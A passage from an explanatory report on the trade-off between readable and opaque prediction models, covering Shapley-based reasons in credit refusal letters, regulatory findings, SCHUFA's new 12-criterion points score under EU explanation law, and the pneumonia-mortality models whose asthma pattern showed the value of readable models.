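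In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers, and Burakov measured how often this happens. They simulated credit files, trained boosted trees on them and computed the reasons for 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the trees treated them most like the applicant. Changing the selection method changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants.

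Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov also knew the true formula for default. When they held the references fixed and computed reasons from that formula instead of the trained model, the leading reason changed for only about 7%, so the model's errors mattered far less than the choice of reference.

One of their simulated applicants was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit and had an account more than 90 days overdue. The random references also averaged 53% of their limits, but only about half had any delinquency. Compared with them, the applicant's main problem was delinquency, with a share of 1.87, and card debt counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. The similar references all had a delinquency but were using only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, the main problem was card debt, with a share of 1.14, and delinquency's share fell to 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov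 chose this case because the change was large, so most people's reasons would shift less.

The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file had the second-largest adverse share in the random comparison. This happened because the simulation included an artificial pattern in which long histories raise the risk of people with high utilisation. Real data may contain no such pattern, but a flexible model could learn a similar one. The law would then let the lender give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying whether the history was too long or too short, and almost any applicant would assume it was too short.

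Either set of references seems to fit the commentary, since everyone in both had only just passed. A lender could compute the reasons with several sets and name every factor that ranks near the top in any of them. The letter would then depend less on the choice of any one set, but it might list more than the four reasons that the CFPB considers useful.

Another approach is to compare the refused applicant with a real person who was accepted. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes a method for boosted trees that retrieves such a case and accounts exactly for the difference between the two scores. Each tree assigns an applicant a number, and the score is the sum of these numbers, so the lender can compare the two people tree by tree. The accepted case has a combination of values that a person really had, whereas a constructed reference may not match any real person. However, an optimiser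 can often find a smaller change that would have been enough for acceptance. The tree-by-tree differences also do not directly give a list of factors, because one tree may use several factors together.

### Testing the vendors' tools

FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University ran the most thorough public test of these tools. Blattner and colleagues obtained American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, with 652 variables for each person, and built four models. Seven technology companies, including Zest AI, took part in the wider study, and some supplied their own models. In the part on refusal letters, five companies' tools and four open-source tools each picked four drivers of the model's prediction for each of 3,000 refused applicants.

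The opaque models were more accurate. Boosted trees had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.820 for a logistic regression. But the regression used only 44 of the 652 variables and the researchers did not tune it, so this gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decision, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests of fidelity, their word for faithfulness. First, they checked whether the model also refused other applicants who resembled the refused person on the four drivers. Second, they improved the four drivers and compared the fall in predicted risk with the change from improving variables picked at random, or variables closely correlated with the drivers.

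The tools that did well on both simple and complex models all used Shapley values and picked the four inputs that raised the applicant's risk most. Other tools did no better than a random choice. The weaker tools included some that ranked inputs by the absolute size of their Shapley values. This is a serious mistake in a refusal letter, because a large negative value means that the input *helped* the applicant, so a lender could give someone's greatest strength as a reason for refusing them. Tools based on LIME, which approximates the model near one applicant with a simple linear model, also struggled with complex models.

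If two inputs are closely correlated, a tool could pass the test based on similar applicants while naming the input that the model hardly uses, because people who share one usually share the other. This is harmless if both inputs lead to the same reason code, as with two measures of late payment. If they lead to different codes, the lender would give a reason that hardly affected the decision. The test that changes the drivers directly is better at catching this, but even for the best tools it produced only small falls in risk, because a complex model gives little weight to any single input.

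The accurate tools mostly agreed. Much of their disagreement came from fine distinctions, such as whether to attribute a refusal to mortgage payments that were 30, 60 or 90 days late, and this disagreement disappeared when Blattner and colleagues combined these into one category. This supports the Wells Fargo practice of grouping inputs first. The agreement does not show the tools were right, since tools that share a method can share its faults.

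Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find each refused applicant a realistic way to qualify within 12 months. They told the companies which variables a person could change and how much those variables typically changed in a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often fell short unless they involved many variables at once or implausibly large changes to a few. Part of the difficulty is that a model cannot predict how a person will follow the advice. Someone told to pay down their credit cards might take out a personal loan to do it. American law does not require lenders to tell applicants how they could qualify, but the Senate committee wanted the reasons for refusal to help people improve their applications.

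The study has limits as a guide to real refusal letters. The data provider hid the names of many variables, so nobody could translate the drivers into reason codes. The models were also simpler to build and less thoroughly checked than those lenders use. The study therefore shows that good tools exist for identifying the drivers of a decision, but it does not test whether those drivers can be translated into reason codes. Later the same year, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reported that lenders, advocates and other interested groups were still debating whether such tools were sufficient.

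A lender could reasonably use a large language model to word its refusal letters, provided it had already computed the reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested three commercial language models, since superseded, on Lending Club loans that had not been used to train the credit models. When given a ranking of factors computed from the credit model, the language models almost always reproduced the top factors correctly. Their own rankings usually matched the computed one poorly. Newer language models may do better, but a guess from the applicant's file and score cannot replace running the credit model.

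### When tests of faithfulness disagree

A lender checking its explanations has to choose a test, and different tests can favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues show this for several standard measures. Comprehensiveness tests whether removing the named factors changes the score a lot, while sufficiency tests whether keeping only those factors leaves the score about the same.

Rosa's case shows how these can conflict. Suppose that removing a factor means replacing it with the value of the original reference, who has a long history. Compare a letter that names her delinquency and inquiries with one that names her utilisation and delinquency:

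| Reasons given | Fall in log-odds when these are removed | Part of the 9.5 gap that remains when only these are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 7 | 3 |

The utilisation letter is better by the removal test, because lowering her utilisation removes the whole joint effect. The inquiries letter is better by the other test, because high utilisation has no effect without the short history. Both tests are accurate about the model. An applicant looking for an error would probably care more about the removal test, while an investigator checking whether the stated reasons were enough to justify the refusal would care more about the other.

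This also makes abuse harder to detect. Since several explanations of one decision can be defensible, a lender could choose one that looks innocuous.

### Zest's defence

Zest AI argues that critics of computed reasons compare them with an ideal that no lender meets. Even with a traditional model, a computer, rather than staff, picks the reasons by comparing the applicant with other people. Simple models can contain dozens of variables, many of them ratios that are hard to interpret. A variable with a large weight may also hardly affect anyone if its value is nearly the same for everybody.

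This is a good argument against treating a scorecard's reasons as self-evident. Omar's lender, in the earlier example, also had to choose a comparison group, and the choice changed the order of his reasons. But a scorecard has no interactions between factors to divide up. Anyone who has the scorecard can also check the arithmetic, whereas checking Zest's reasons requires running the model.

Zest also says that choosing an interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". The evidence from consumer credit files does not support this, since carefully built readable models often came within 0.01 of the best AUC. Zest says its models have in many cases let lenders approve 40% more Black and Hispanic borrowers without taking on more risk. That would be a large benefit, but the white paper does not compare those models with a well-built readable model on the same data.

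Its strongest technical point is that exact Shapley values are computed from the model itself, while LIME's values come from an approximation of the model. A lender can therefore be sure that the shares assigned to each factor add up to the real difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. The lender still has to decide which reference to use and whether the largest shares are the principal reasons for refusal.

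Zest also reports a test on one of its own underwriting models. For each reason the lender gave, Zest replaced the related inputs with values from approved borrowers, then recalculated the score and the reasons. In an illustration, an applicant called Marie has a 58% risk, and the lender gives recent delinquencies as a reason for refusal. With approved borrowers' delinquency records, her risk falls to 27% and that reason drops off the list. On the real model, scores improved by an average of 15% to 53%, depending on the reason, and every reason moved down the rankings.

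The improved scores are useful evidence that the named factors counted against applicants. The lower rankings add very little, because a factor on which an applicant matches approved borrowers will normally have a Shapley value near zero. The test also checks only the listed reasons. Rosa's original letter would pass it, since removing either her delinquency or her inquiries improves her score and takes that factor off the list. Zest would need to run the same test on the factors the lender left out to find the ones that would have helped her most.

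### What the authorities found

In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from its examinations of lenders that used complex scoring models. Examiners found that some lenders had not done enough to make sure the reasons in their refusal letters were accurate. They directed these lenders to test and validate their methods for choosing reasons. The findings do not show how many applicants received a wrong reason.

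In a footnote to its 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB had already warned lenders that they must validate the accuracy of explanations that only approximate a model. Blattner and colleagues note that the agency did not specify how. The CFPB withdrew the circular four months after publishing its examination findings, and lenders still have no official test of whether such explanations are accurate.

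Lenders can still face state claims over the reasons they give for refusal when federal supervision is weaker. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its underwriting, which included an AI model. The state's main concern was unfair treatment of Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, but it also alleged that Earnest had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. No court ruled on the allegations, and the case offers little evidence about Shapley values in particular.

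A lender that uses a good Shapley method with sensible groups and references can probably meet the legal duty to name factors that it actually considered. Its explanations may still do little to help applicants find errors or qualify next time, especially when factors interact. Most lenders' compliance is unverified, because the public evidence consists of vendors' tests, simulations and one independent study that did not cover the writing of refusal letters. Lenders that use opaque models still have the duty, but the models make it much harder for outsiders to tell whether they have met it.

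Banning opaque models would make checking easier, but it might not serve the law's purposes best. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, whose work on 300,000 credit files came up earlier, found that a regulator could do better by inspecting an opaque model for the specific problem it was worried about. The FinRegLab study offers some support for this. Companies used explanations to find the variables that contributed most to racial disparities, but dropping those variables, as the companies recommended, hardly reduced the disparities and made predictions noticeably worse. Automated searches that looked directly for fairer models found much better compromises between fairness and accuracy. This suggests that regulators should aim at the outcome they want, which may not require a general account of how the model works.

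A lender could apply the same idea to refusal letters. To help applicants correct errors, it could rerun the model with each doubtful entry in the file corrected, alone and in pairs, and tell them which corrections would have changed the decision. For Rosa, the credit history and card balance would then come first. Testing pairs would detect penalties like the one for bankruptcy or repossession. Regulation B lets lenders send this information with the principal reasons but does not require it.

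## Germany's 12-criterion SCHUFA score and the European right to an explanation

An American lender doesn't have to tell Rosa, the applicant in the earlier example, which changes to her file would have got her the loan. In the European Union, a court may accept that kind of information as the explanation the law requires. The duty to explain comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One of the two leading cases concerned SCHUFA, a private credit bureau with data on about 68 million people in Germany. In March 2026, SCHUFA launched a score that anyone can calculate by adding 12 numbers.

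### The rulings and the newer laws

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. The Court rejected the bureaus' argument that they made no decisions because the bank refused the loan. The case involved a person who had been refused a loan and had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their score. SCHUFA had given only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. According to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services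 firms*, the ruling means that both the bureau and the lender need one of the three exceptions to the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, and the applicant can ask for a human to review the decision.

A lender can stay outside Article 22 by giving the score less weight. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said that demand for scores had not fallen after the ruling and that a few customers had changed their procedures, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*.

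The second case, C-203/22, concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which of their data had been used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

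Nina's second lender, with its several hundred decision trees, therefore could not comply by printing them out. It might comply by telling her that with an ordinary card balance her risk would have been 6% instead of 18%. That explanation is more than an American refusal letter has to contain, but the lender could give it without a readable model. A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. In a dispute, it must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

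German courts are still working out how much detail this requires. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside judgments in four cases about SCHUFA's explanations of its method and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in October 2023, gives consumers the right to ask for a clear explanation of a lender's assessment if it involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Unlike Article 22, this right does not depend on the decision being *solely* automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off each refusal. It covers both the lender's own model and any score the lender buys. Germany's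 law implementing the directive also added a section on scoring to the Federal Data Protection Act. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), calls this the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring.

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and imposes duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Whether a points table fitted by ordinary statistics counts as an AI system is debatable. Article 86 of the Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that for consumer credit the directive's right applies instead.

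Górski also argues that a technical explanation isn't enough, and that lenders should have to justify a decision as well as describe how the model reached it. An applicant who learns that their age contributed 40% towards a rejection still doesn't know whether the lender was entitled to consider age.

### Adding up the points

The new score replaces six industry scores, for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order. Until March 2026, consumers who asked for their score usually saw a separate "basic score", which Birkholz admitted played no real part in companies' decisions.

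Accounts differ on how much simpler the new score is. Huertas says its 12 criteria replace about 250 data attributes, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the old number at about 100 criteria. According to a Handelsblatt report republished by BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, SCHUFA picked the 12 from 250 possible criteria. The larger figure may therefore be the amount of data available rather than the amount any one score used.

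SCHUFA publishes the points for each criterion. Suppose that Lena has lived in the same flat and had the same bank account, with an overdraft, for 10 years. She has never had a credit card or a loan, and in the past year two online shops have checked her credit:

| Criterion | Lena | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 10 years | 49 | 69 |
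| Age of oldest credit card | No card | 24 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 10 years | 63 | 94 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | None | 36 | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | None | 117 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | Two | 71 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | None | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | No loan | 61 | 61 |
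| Instalment loan record | Never had one | 9 | 19 |
| Mortgage or mortgage guarantee | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 38 |
| Total | | 798 | 999 |

The lowest possible total is 100, because someone with a recently settled default still gets 100 points for the first criterion. According to Expatica, a website for people moving abroad, scores of 776 or more are "outstanding", those from 709 to 775 "good" and those from 642 to 708 "acceptable".

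Lena now moves to another city. She gets no points for her address in the first seven months, so her score falls to 735. She then takes out her first credit card. The bank's inquiry reduces her points for accounts and cards from 117 to 82. She also loses the 24 points she had for having no card, because SCHUFA gives none for a card less than six months old. Her score is now 676, which lowers her rating from outstanding to acceptable even though she has paid every bill on time.

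She can see why, and what will happen next. After a year the inquiry will no longer count and her score will be at least 740, if nothing else changes. Her card will then be worth 23 points, still one fewer than having no card. According to SCHUFA, a default would leave her score 164 points lower just after she settled it and still 112 points lower two years later.

As with Omar's scorecard, each change lowers Lena's score by the same number of points whatever else is in her file, and SCHUFA designed it that way. Andre Muhle, who ran its decision strategies department, told reporters that under the old scores a credit card application could affect six factors, which also interacted. SCHUFA aimed to cut this to two or three and remove the interactions as far as possible. Lena's new card changed two factors. The main exception to adding up points is an unpaid default, in which case SCHUFA calculates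 no score and only tells companies that the default exists.

Lena still doesn't know whether 676 is enough. Each company sets its own threshold and may look at other things, such as her income.

### An undisclosed effect on accuracy

SCHUFA does not appear to have published any figure comparing the new score's predictive power with that of the old ones, so any loss of accuracy is undisclosed. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says the new score still predicts well and that corporate customers' own tests have confirmed this.

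SCHUFA had developed the old industry scores in 2016 from 2014 data. While the new model was still in development, Muhle said that newer data alone would have significantly improved the score's ability to separate good risks from bad ones, but that removing hard-to-explain factors, such as the number of credit cards, gave up that gain. SCHUFA expected the new score to separate risks about as well as the old ones.

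Even if that is what happened, the legibility tax is not zero. Suppose the old scores had an AUC of 0.80, a complicated score built on new data would have reached 0.82, and the new score has 0.80. Customers would notice no loss, but the AUC would be 0.02 lower than it could have been without the readability requirement. The tax could be higher still if a machine learning model would have exceeded 0.82. Birkholz ruled out complex AI models because they would have made the score harder to explain, and SCHUFA kept using logistic regression.

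Part of any loss may come from using a single score for different kinds of debt, rather than from making the score readable. People who fall behind on a bank loan may differ from those who don't pay for clothes they ordered online. SCHUFA could have published six separate points tables instead, which would have been readable but less convenient for consumers.

Using only 12 criteria doesn't have to reduce accuracy much, as the 10-variable models of Lending Club loans showed. But Schwartz and colleagues chose those models' variables purely for their predictive importance, whereas SCHUFA also wanted criteria that people could understand and influence.

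SCHUFA says that 83% of people stayed in the same category, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from outstanding to good. These figures don't measure the score's accuracy. A new score could leave everyone in the same category but rank them less accurately within it, or it could move many people and be right about most of them.

### Slow uptake and the scores that remain

According to SCHUFA, about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores were using the new score at launch, including eight of the 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to use it by the end of 2026. Companies have until the end of 2028 to switch.

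Birkholz hoped to have the score on the market by the end of 2024, but companies could not test and use it until April 2025. SCHUFA then postponed the consumer launch from late 2025 to early 2026 to give more companies time to convert their systems. About two-thirds of its largest customers had agreed to switch in 2025, but most of them had not done so by March 2026.

Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch to the new score. European supervisors want the models banks use to calculate capital requirements to be explainable, but replacing a complicated input with a readable one does not exempt a bank from approval. Retailers and phone companies do not need a bank supervisor's permission, and SCHUFA lists retail and online shopping companies among the early users. These companies still have to reset their thresholds, because the old percentages do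 not convert directly into the new points, so a former score of 98.5% does not become 985 points.

A loss of accuracy could also hold companies back. It would matter most to the largest lenders, which have the most money riding on small differences in prediction, and they have been slower to switch than companies in general. But the largest customers are also likely to have the most complicated systems, and many are probably banks that need approval. Before the final model existed, Birkholz was already predicting that banks would need two to three years, which suggests that approval and the work of switching explain much of the delay. After 2028, the pace of switching will be weaker evidence about accuracy, since companies will have to switch or do without a general SCHUFA score.

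During the transition, Lena may look up a score of 676 and then apply to a bank that still uses the old bank score. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia points out in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) that consumers cannot tell which score a company is using in the meantime, or how that score was calculated.

SCHUFA also sells scores that were never part of the reform, and said from the beginning that the reform would not cover models built for individual customers. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA was offering other scores alongside the new one, including one for mortgages, and that some of them were more complex. SCHUFA denied that it was less transparent than it claimed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

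Many banks then combine SCHUFA's score with their own information on income and spending. The reform does not make the banks' internal models readable, and it could make them more complicated. Huertas advises firms to consider whether the 12 criteria are enough or whether they need extra data or models of their own. A lender that added them might recover the lost accuracy, but applicants would be able to read only the SCHUFA part of the calculation.

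### What consumers complained about

In June 2026, vzbv analysed complaints about the new score that consumer advice centres had recorded between March and May. The centres pass on cases they find especially striking, so the analysis cannot show how common the problems are.

Several people had dropped a category or more although nothing in their finances had changed. One said that his score fell sharply under the new system a day after it had risen under the old one. Others asked SCHUFA for the reasons and received only general information about the method, even though SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent one. This may be partly because they wanted to know why their score had *changed*. Anyone can now add up the new score, but the old one was never explained in the same way, so nobody outside SCHUFA can account for the difference.

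Other people understood the criteria and objected to them. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, yet scored 695. The points table leaves out savings and income, and it favours people who have borrowed successfully. Someone who has never had a credit card, an instalment loan or a mortgage misses out on 122 points.

A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary facts about being young as risks. Huertas lists age as one of SCHUFA's criteria, but it is not among the 12 published ones. Four of those do reward long histories or home ownership. Suppose a 22-year-old opened a bank account at 18, moved seven months ago, and has no card, debts or recent inquiries from banks. With a perfect payment record, this person scores 743, which is rated "good" but is 33 points short of "outstanding". According to Jäger, SCHUFA says two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in the top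 two categories.

Another consumer asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA answers that people who have recently moved in are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether a lender should be allowed to hold a move against someone. Górski wants the right to an explanation to fill this gap. Publishing the points makes the question easier to debate, because people can now see that a move can lower a score by as much as 94 points.

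A score with readable points can also be based on wrong data. One man found that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his address and was told that he could correct it only with an official certificate, which he would have to pay for. He could at least work out how many points he was losing because of the mistake.

### SCHUFA's reasons for changing

SCHUFA describes the reform as voluntary, while legal commentators cited by Huertas think the two rulings made more transparency practically unavoidable. The timing partly supports SCHUFA, which began its transparency initiative and the new score project in 2022, before either ruling. However, the first case had reached the Court of Justice in 2021, so SCHUFA already knew it might lose.

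SCHUFA also had commercial reasons to replace its scores, which dated from 2016. Since then, small loans, online shopping and comparison websites had become more common. Under the old scores, someone who compared several credit cards online could lose points for each inquiry. The new score counts all inquiries within 28 days as one, and SCHUFA says that inquiries now have a weight of around 20%, compared with 40% in the old bank score. This is consistent with the points table, in which the two criteria for inquiries account for 216 of the 999 points. SCHUFA could have made the same corrections with a new but complicated score.

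Political criticism and public distrust better explain the readable design. SCHUFA had tried to satisfy critics with an online simulator, but because the old factors interacted, the simulator often could not show how a new contract would affect someone's score. Birkholz acknowledged that it could not be completely satisfactory. A simulator would have been closer than a new model to what the Court later suggested in the Austrian case, and a better one might have met the legal standard on its own.

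SCHUFA kept its specialised scores, which also suggests that the law was only part of its reason for switching to a points table. The right to an explanation applies to any score a lender relies on heavily, including one for mortgages. If SCHUFA had thought only a points table would comply, it would have had the same reason to replace those scores too.

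## The pneumonia risk model and clinical point scores

SCHUFA switched to a points table after two court rulings and years of public criticism. Doctors have used points tables for decades with no law requiring them to. In the 1990s, an American research team decided against using its most accurate model on patients because nobody could read it.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home, where care costs far less. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Clinical experts picked 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other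 4,352.

The models included a logistic regression, a program that learned if-then rules, and a neural network with about 600 weights. For each model, the team took the patients with the lowest predicted risk and calculated the share who had died. Among the 30% at lowest predicted risk, the death rate was below 1.5% for every model. When the team varied the group from 10% to 60% of patients, the models' death rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. Even a difference that small could matter when the rate is only 1% or 2%, but the test had too few patients to tell the models apart. The team calculated that it would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to distinguish another model from the logistic regression.

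The neural network had a clearer lead on a second dataset, which included people whom doctors had treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. They predicted death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. These are four of their 11 models:

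| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.863 |
| Simple Bayes | 0.851 |
| 35 learned rules | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 |

The gap of 0.09 between the neural network and the logistic regression greatly overstates how much predictive performance is lost by requiring a readable model. The 35 rules and simple Bayes both came within 0.012 of the network. Simple Bayes adds up the evidence from each finding separately, so it is in effect a very long points table. Only 79 patients in the test set had a bad outcome, so a difference of 0.012 could easily be due to chance. The logistic regression also did better, at 0.829, when Cooper and colleagues trained it on half as many patients. They suspected that their way of choosing its variables had caused the lower score with more patients.

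### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The rule learner came from Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Ideally, they wanted a model that a doctor could work out on paper. One of its rules classed patients as low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. They penalized the program heavily for classing patients who later died as low risk. At one penalty setting, it classed 35% of the test patients as low risk, and 1% of those died.

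On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below the average.

Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if doctors sent them home, but doctors give them intensive care and only 5% die, compared with 11% of other patients. The records contain only the 5% death rate, so a model trained on them ranks asthmatics among the safest patients. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would lose the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

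Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed this problem. Those with asthma would also have received intensive care, so the pattern would have made the predictions more accurate. Correcting it would slightly lower the measured AUC but make the model safer. A legibility tax measured on such data can therefore include accuracy that the opaque model gains from a dangerous pattern.

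The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients, but rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight. The project went ahead only with models that people could read.

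The 1997 comparison includes asthma among its variables but does not report the rule that asthma lowers risk, so this account relies on the memory of Caruana, who worked on the original project and later developed readable models. The 2005 paper still recommended looking for the most accurate model. It estimated that following the neural network's recommendations in emergency departments could save almost $1.5 billion a year, because doctors would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients instead of 280. Five patients in each group sent home had a bad outcome.

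That estimate compares the network with doctors, not with the 35 rules, which might have saved nearly as much. Following the network's predictions would have sent home 132 patients whom doctors had kept in hospital, and the estimate assumes they would have done just as well at home. Cooper and colleagues considered this reasonable because the patients' risk was so low. But the asthma pattern shows that a patient's risk can look low because of hospital care.

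### The same patients in 2015

Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on the 14,199 patients and fitted an additive model, an early version of the explainable boosting machine described in the section on credit models. After fitting a curve for each of the 46 variables, they ranked all 1,035 pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error each pair could explain. They then added the best 10 pairs, a number they chose by cross-validation. They repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation between the fits to draw error bars on each curve.

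Each curve shows how much a variable adds to a patient's log-odds of dying. The average patient starts at about −2.2, a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both, the total is −0.85, a 30% risk, if nothing else changes the risk. A reader can look up each pair of variables in the model on a coloured grid. The grid for age and cancer, for instance, shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

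The team also tested the method on a much larger task, predicting which of about 100,000 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The results were:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

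On the pneumonia data, the best neural networks of the 1990s had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, so the original project gave up about that much by choosing logistic regression. Caruana later wrote in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the new model was as accurate as the best of those networks, so a more accurate readable model would have recovered nearly all of the loss.

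Much of that loss came from how experts had prepared the data for the logistic regression, cutting age and other continuous variables into ranges. When Caruana and colleagues gave their own model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The 1990s team could not easily have avoided this loss, because the new method draws its curves with boosted trees, which were not yet in common use.

### Would doctors have found other errors?

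The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. The original team had readable models of these patients but did not notice the lung disease or chest pain patterns. People can therefore miss errors in a readable model, and although a more detailed one revealed more of them, nobody knows how many remain.

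The asthma rule was also easy to notice because it contradicted what doctors already knew. An error that matched their expectations would probably have stayed in the model. The 2015 model has small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might be due to changes in activity or health insurance at retirement, and that the second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They acknowledge that either jump could be an accident of the data. People can think of a plausible reason for almost any curve, so it is hard to reject a false curve by reading it.

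The readmission model's size is another problem. It has more than 4,000 terms, and for each of three patients the team presented only the six that added most to the patient's risk. A doctor can check a single prediction this way, but is unlikely to find an error in one of the thousands of terms if it affects only a few patients.

The team could also have found the asthma error by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record, rerunning the neural network and seeing the predicted risk fall. Doing this for all 46 variables would have taken little effort but would have missed patterns that depend on several variables at once. Good documentation helps too. The 2015 curves showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, which surprised Caruana and colleagues. A note in the 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues had already explained that the database stored normal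 and missing values as zero.

Finding an error is also easier than correcting it. The records do not show how many asthmatic patients would have died at home, so a doctor who edits that part of the model has to guess the risk. Deleting the asthma variable and retraining might not help, because the model could learn the same pattern from a related variable such as wheezing.

The pneumonia case is good evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous error that ordinary accuracy tests would miss. But it is one case, remembered because someone caught the error, so it cannot show how often doctors catch such errors. Experiments that show clinicians faulty models, discussed later with imaging devices, provide better evidence of how often they do.

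### Why doctors still use point scores

Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used the records of the 14,199 patients to create a practical score for doctors, the Pneumonia Severity Index. It sorts patients into five risk classes using 20 variables, which do not include asthma. According to Cooper and colleagues, the index predicted deaths well in the later group of 2,287 patients.

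Other scores are simpler. CHA₂DS₂-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points each for a previous stroke and for being 75 or older, and one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, being female and being 65 to 74. A 76-year-old woman with diabetes scores 4. APACHE II, which measures how ill intensive-care patients are, adds up points for 12 physiological measurements, age and chronic illness.

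Convenience was an early reason for such scores. A doctor could add up the points at the bedside, and a short score required fewer tests and less typing. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues expected hospitals to need paper tools less as they computerised their records. Hospitals have since done so, but doctors still use point scores, so convenience cannot be the only reason.

A published score is easy to move between hospitals because anyone with the points can test it on their own patients. *Comparing the predictive discrimination of machine learning models for ordinal outcomes* (2025) notes that developers can easily turn a regression formula into a simple score or build it into a phone app. Doctors also learn what a score of 4 means, and guidelines can tie treatments to it. Replacing a familiar score would mean changing those guidelines and retraining staff, much as SCHUFA's customers have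 to reset their thresholds. An old score can therefore survive even if a better one exists, including one that is also readable.

### Learning the points by optimisation

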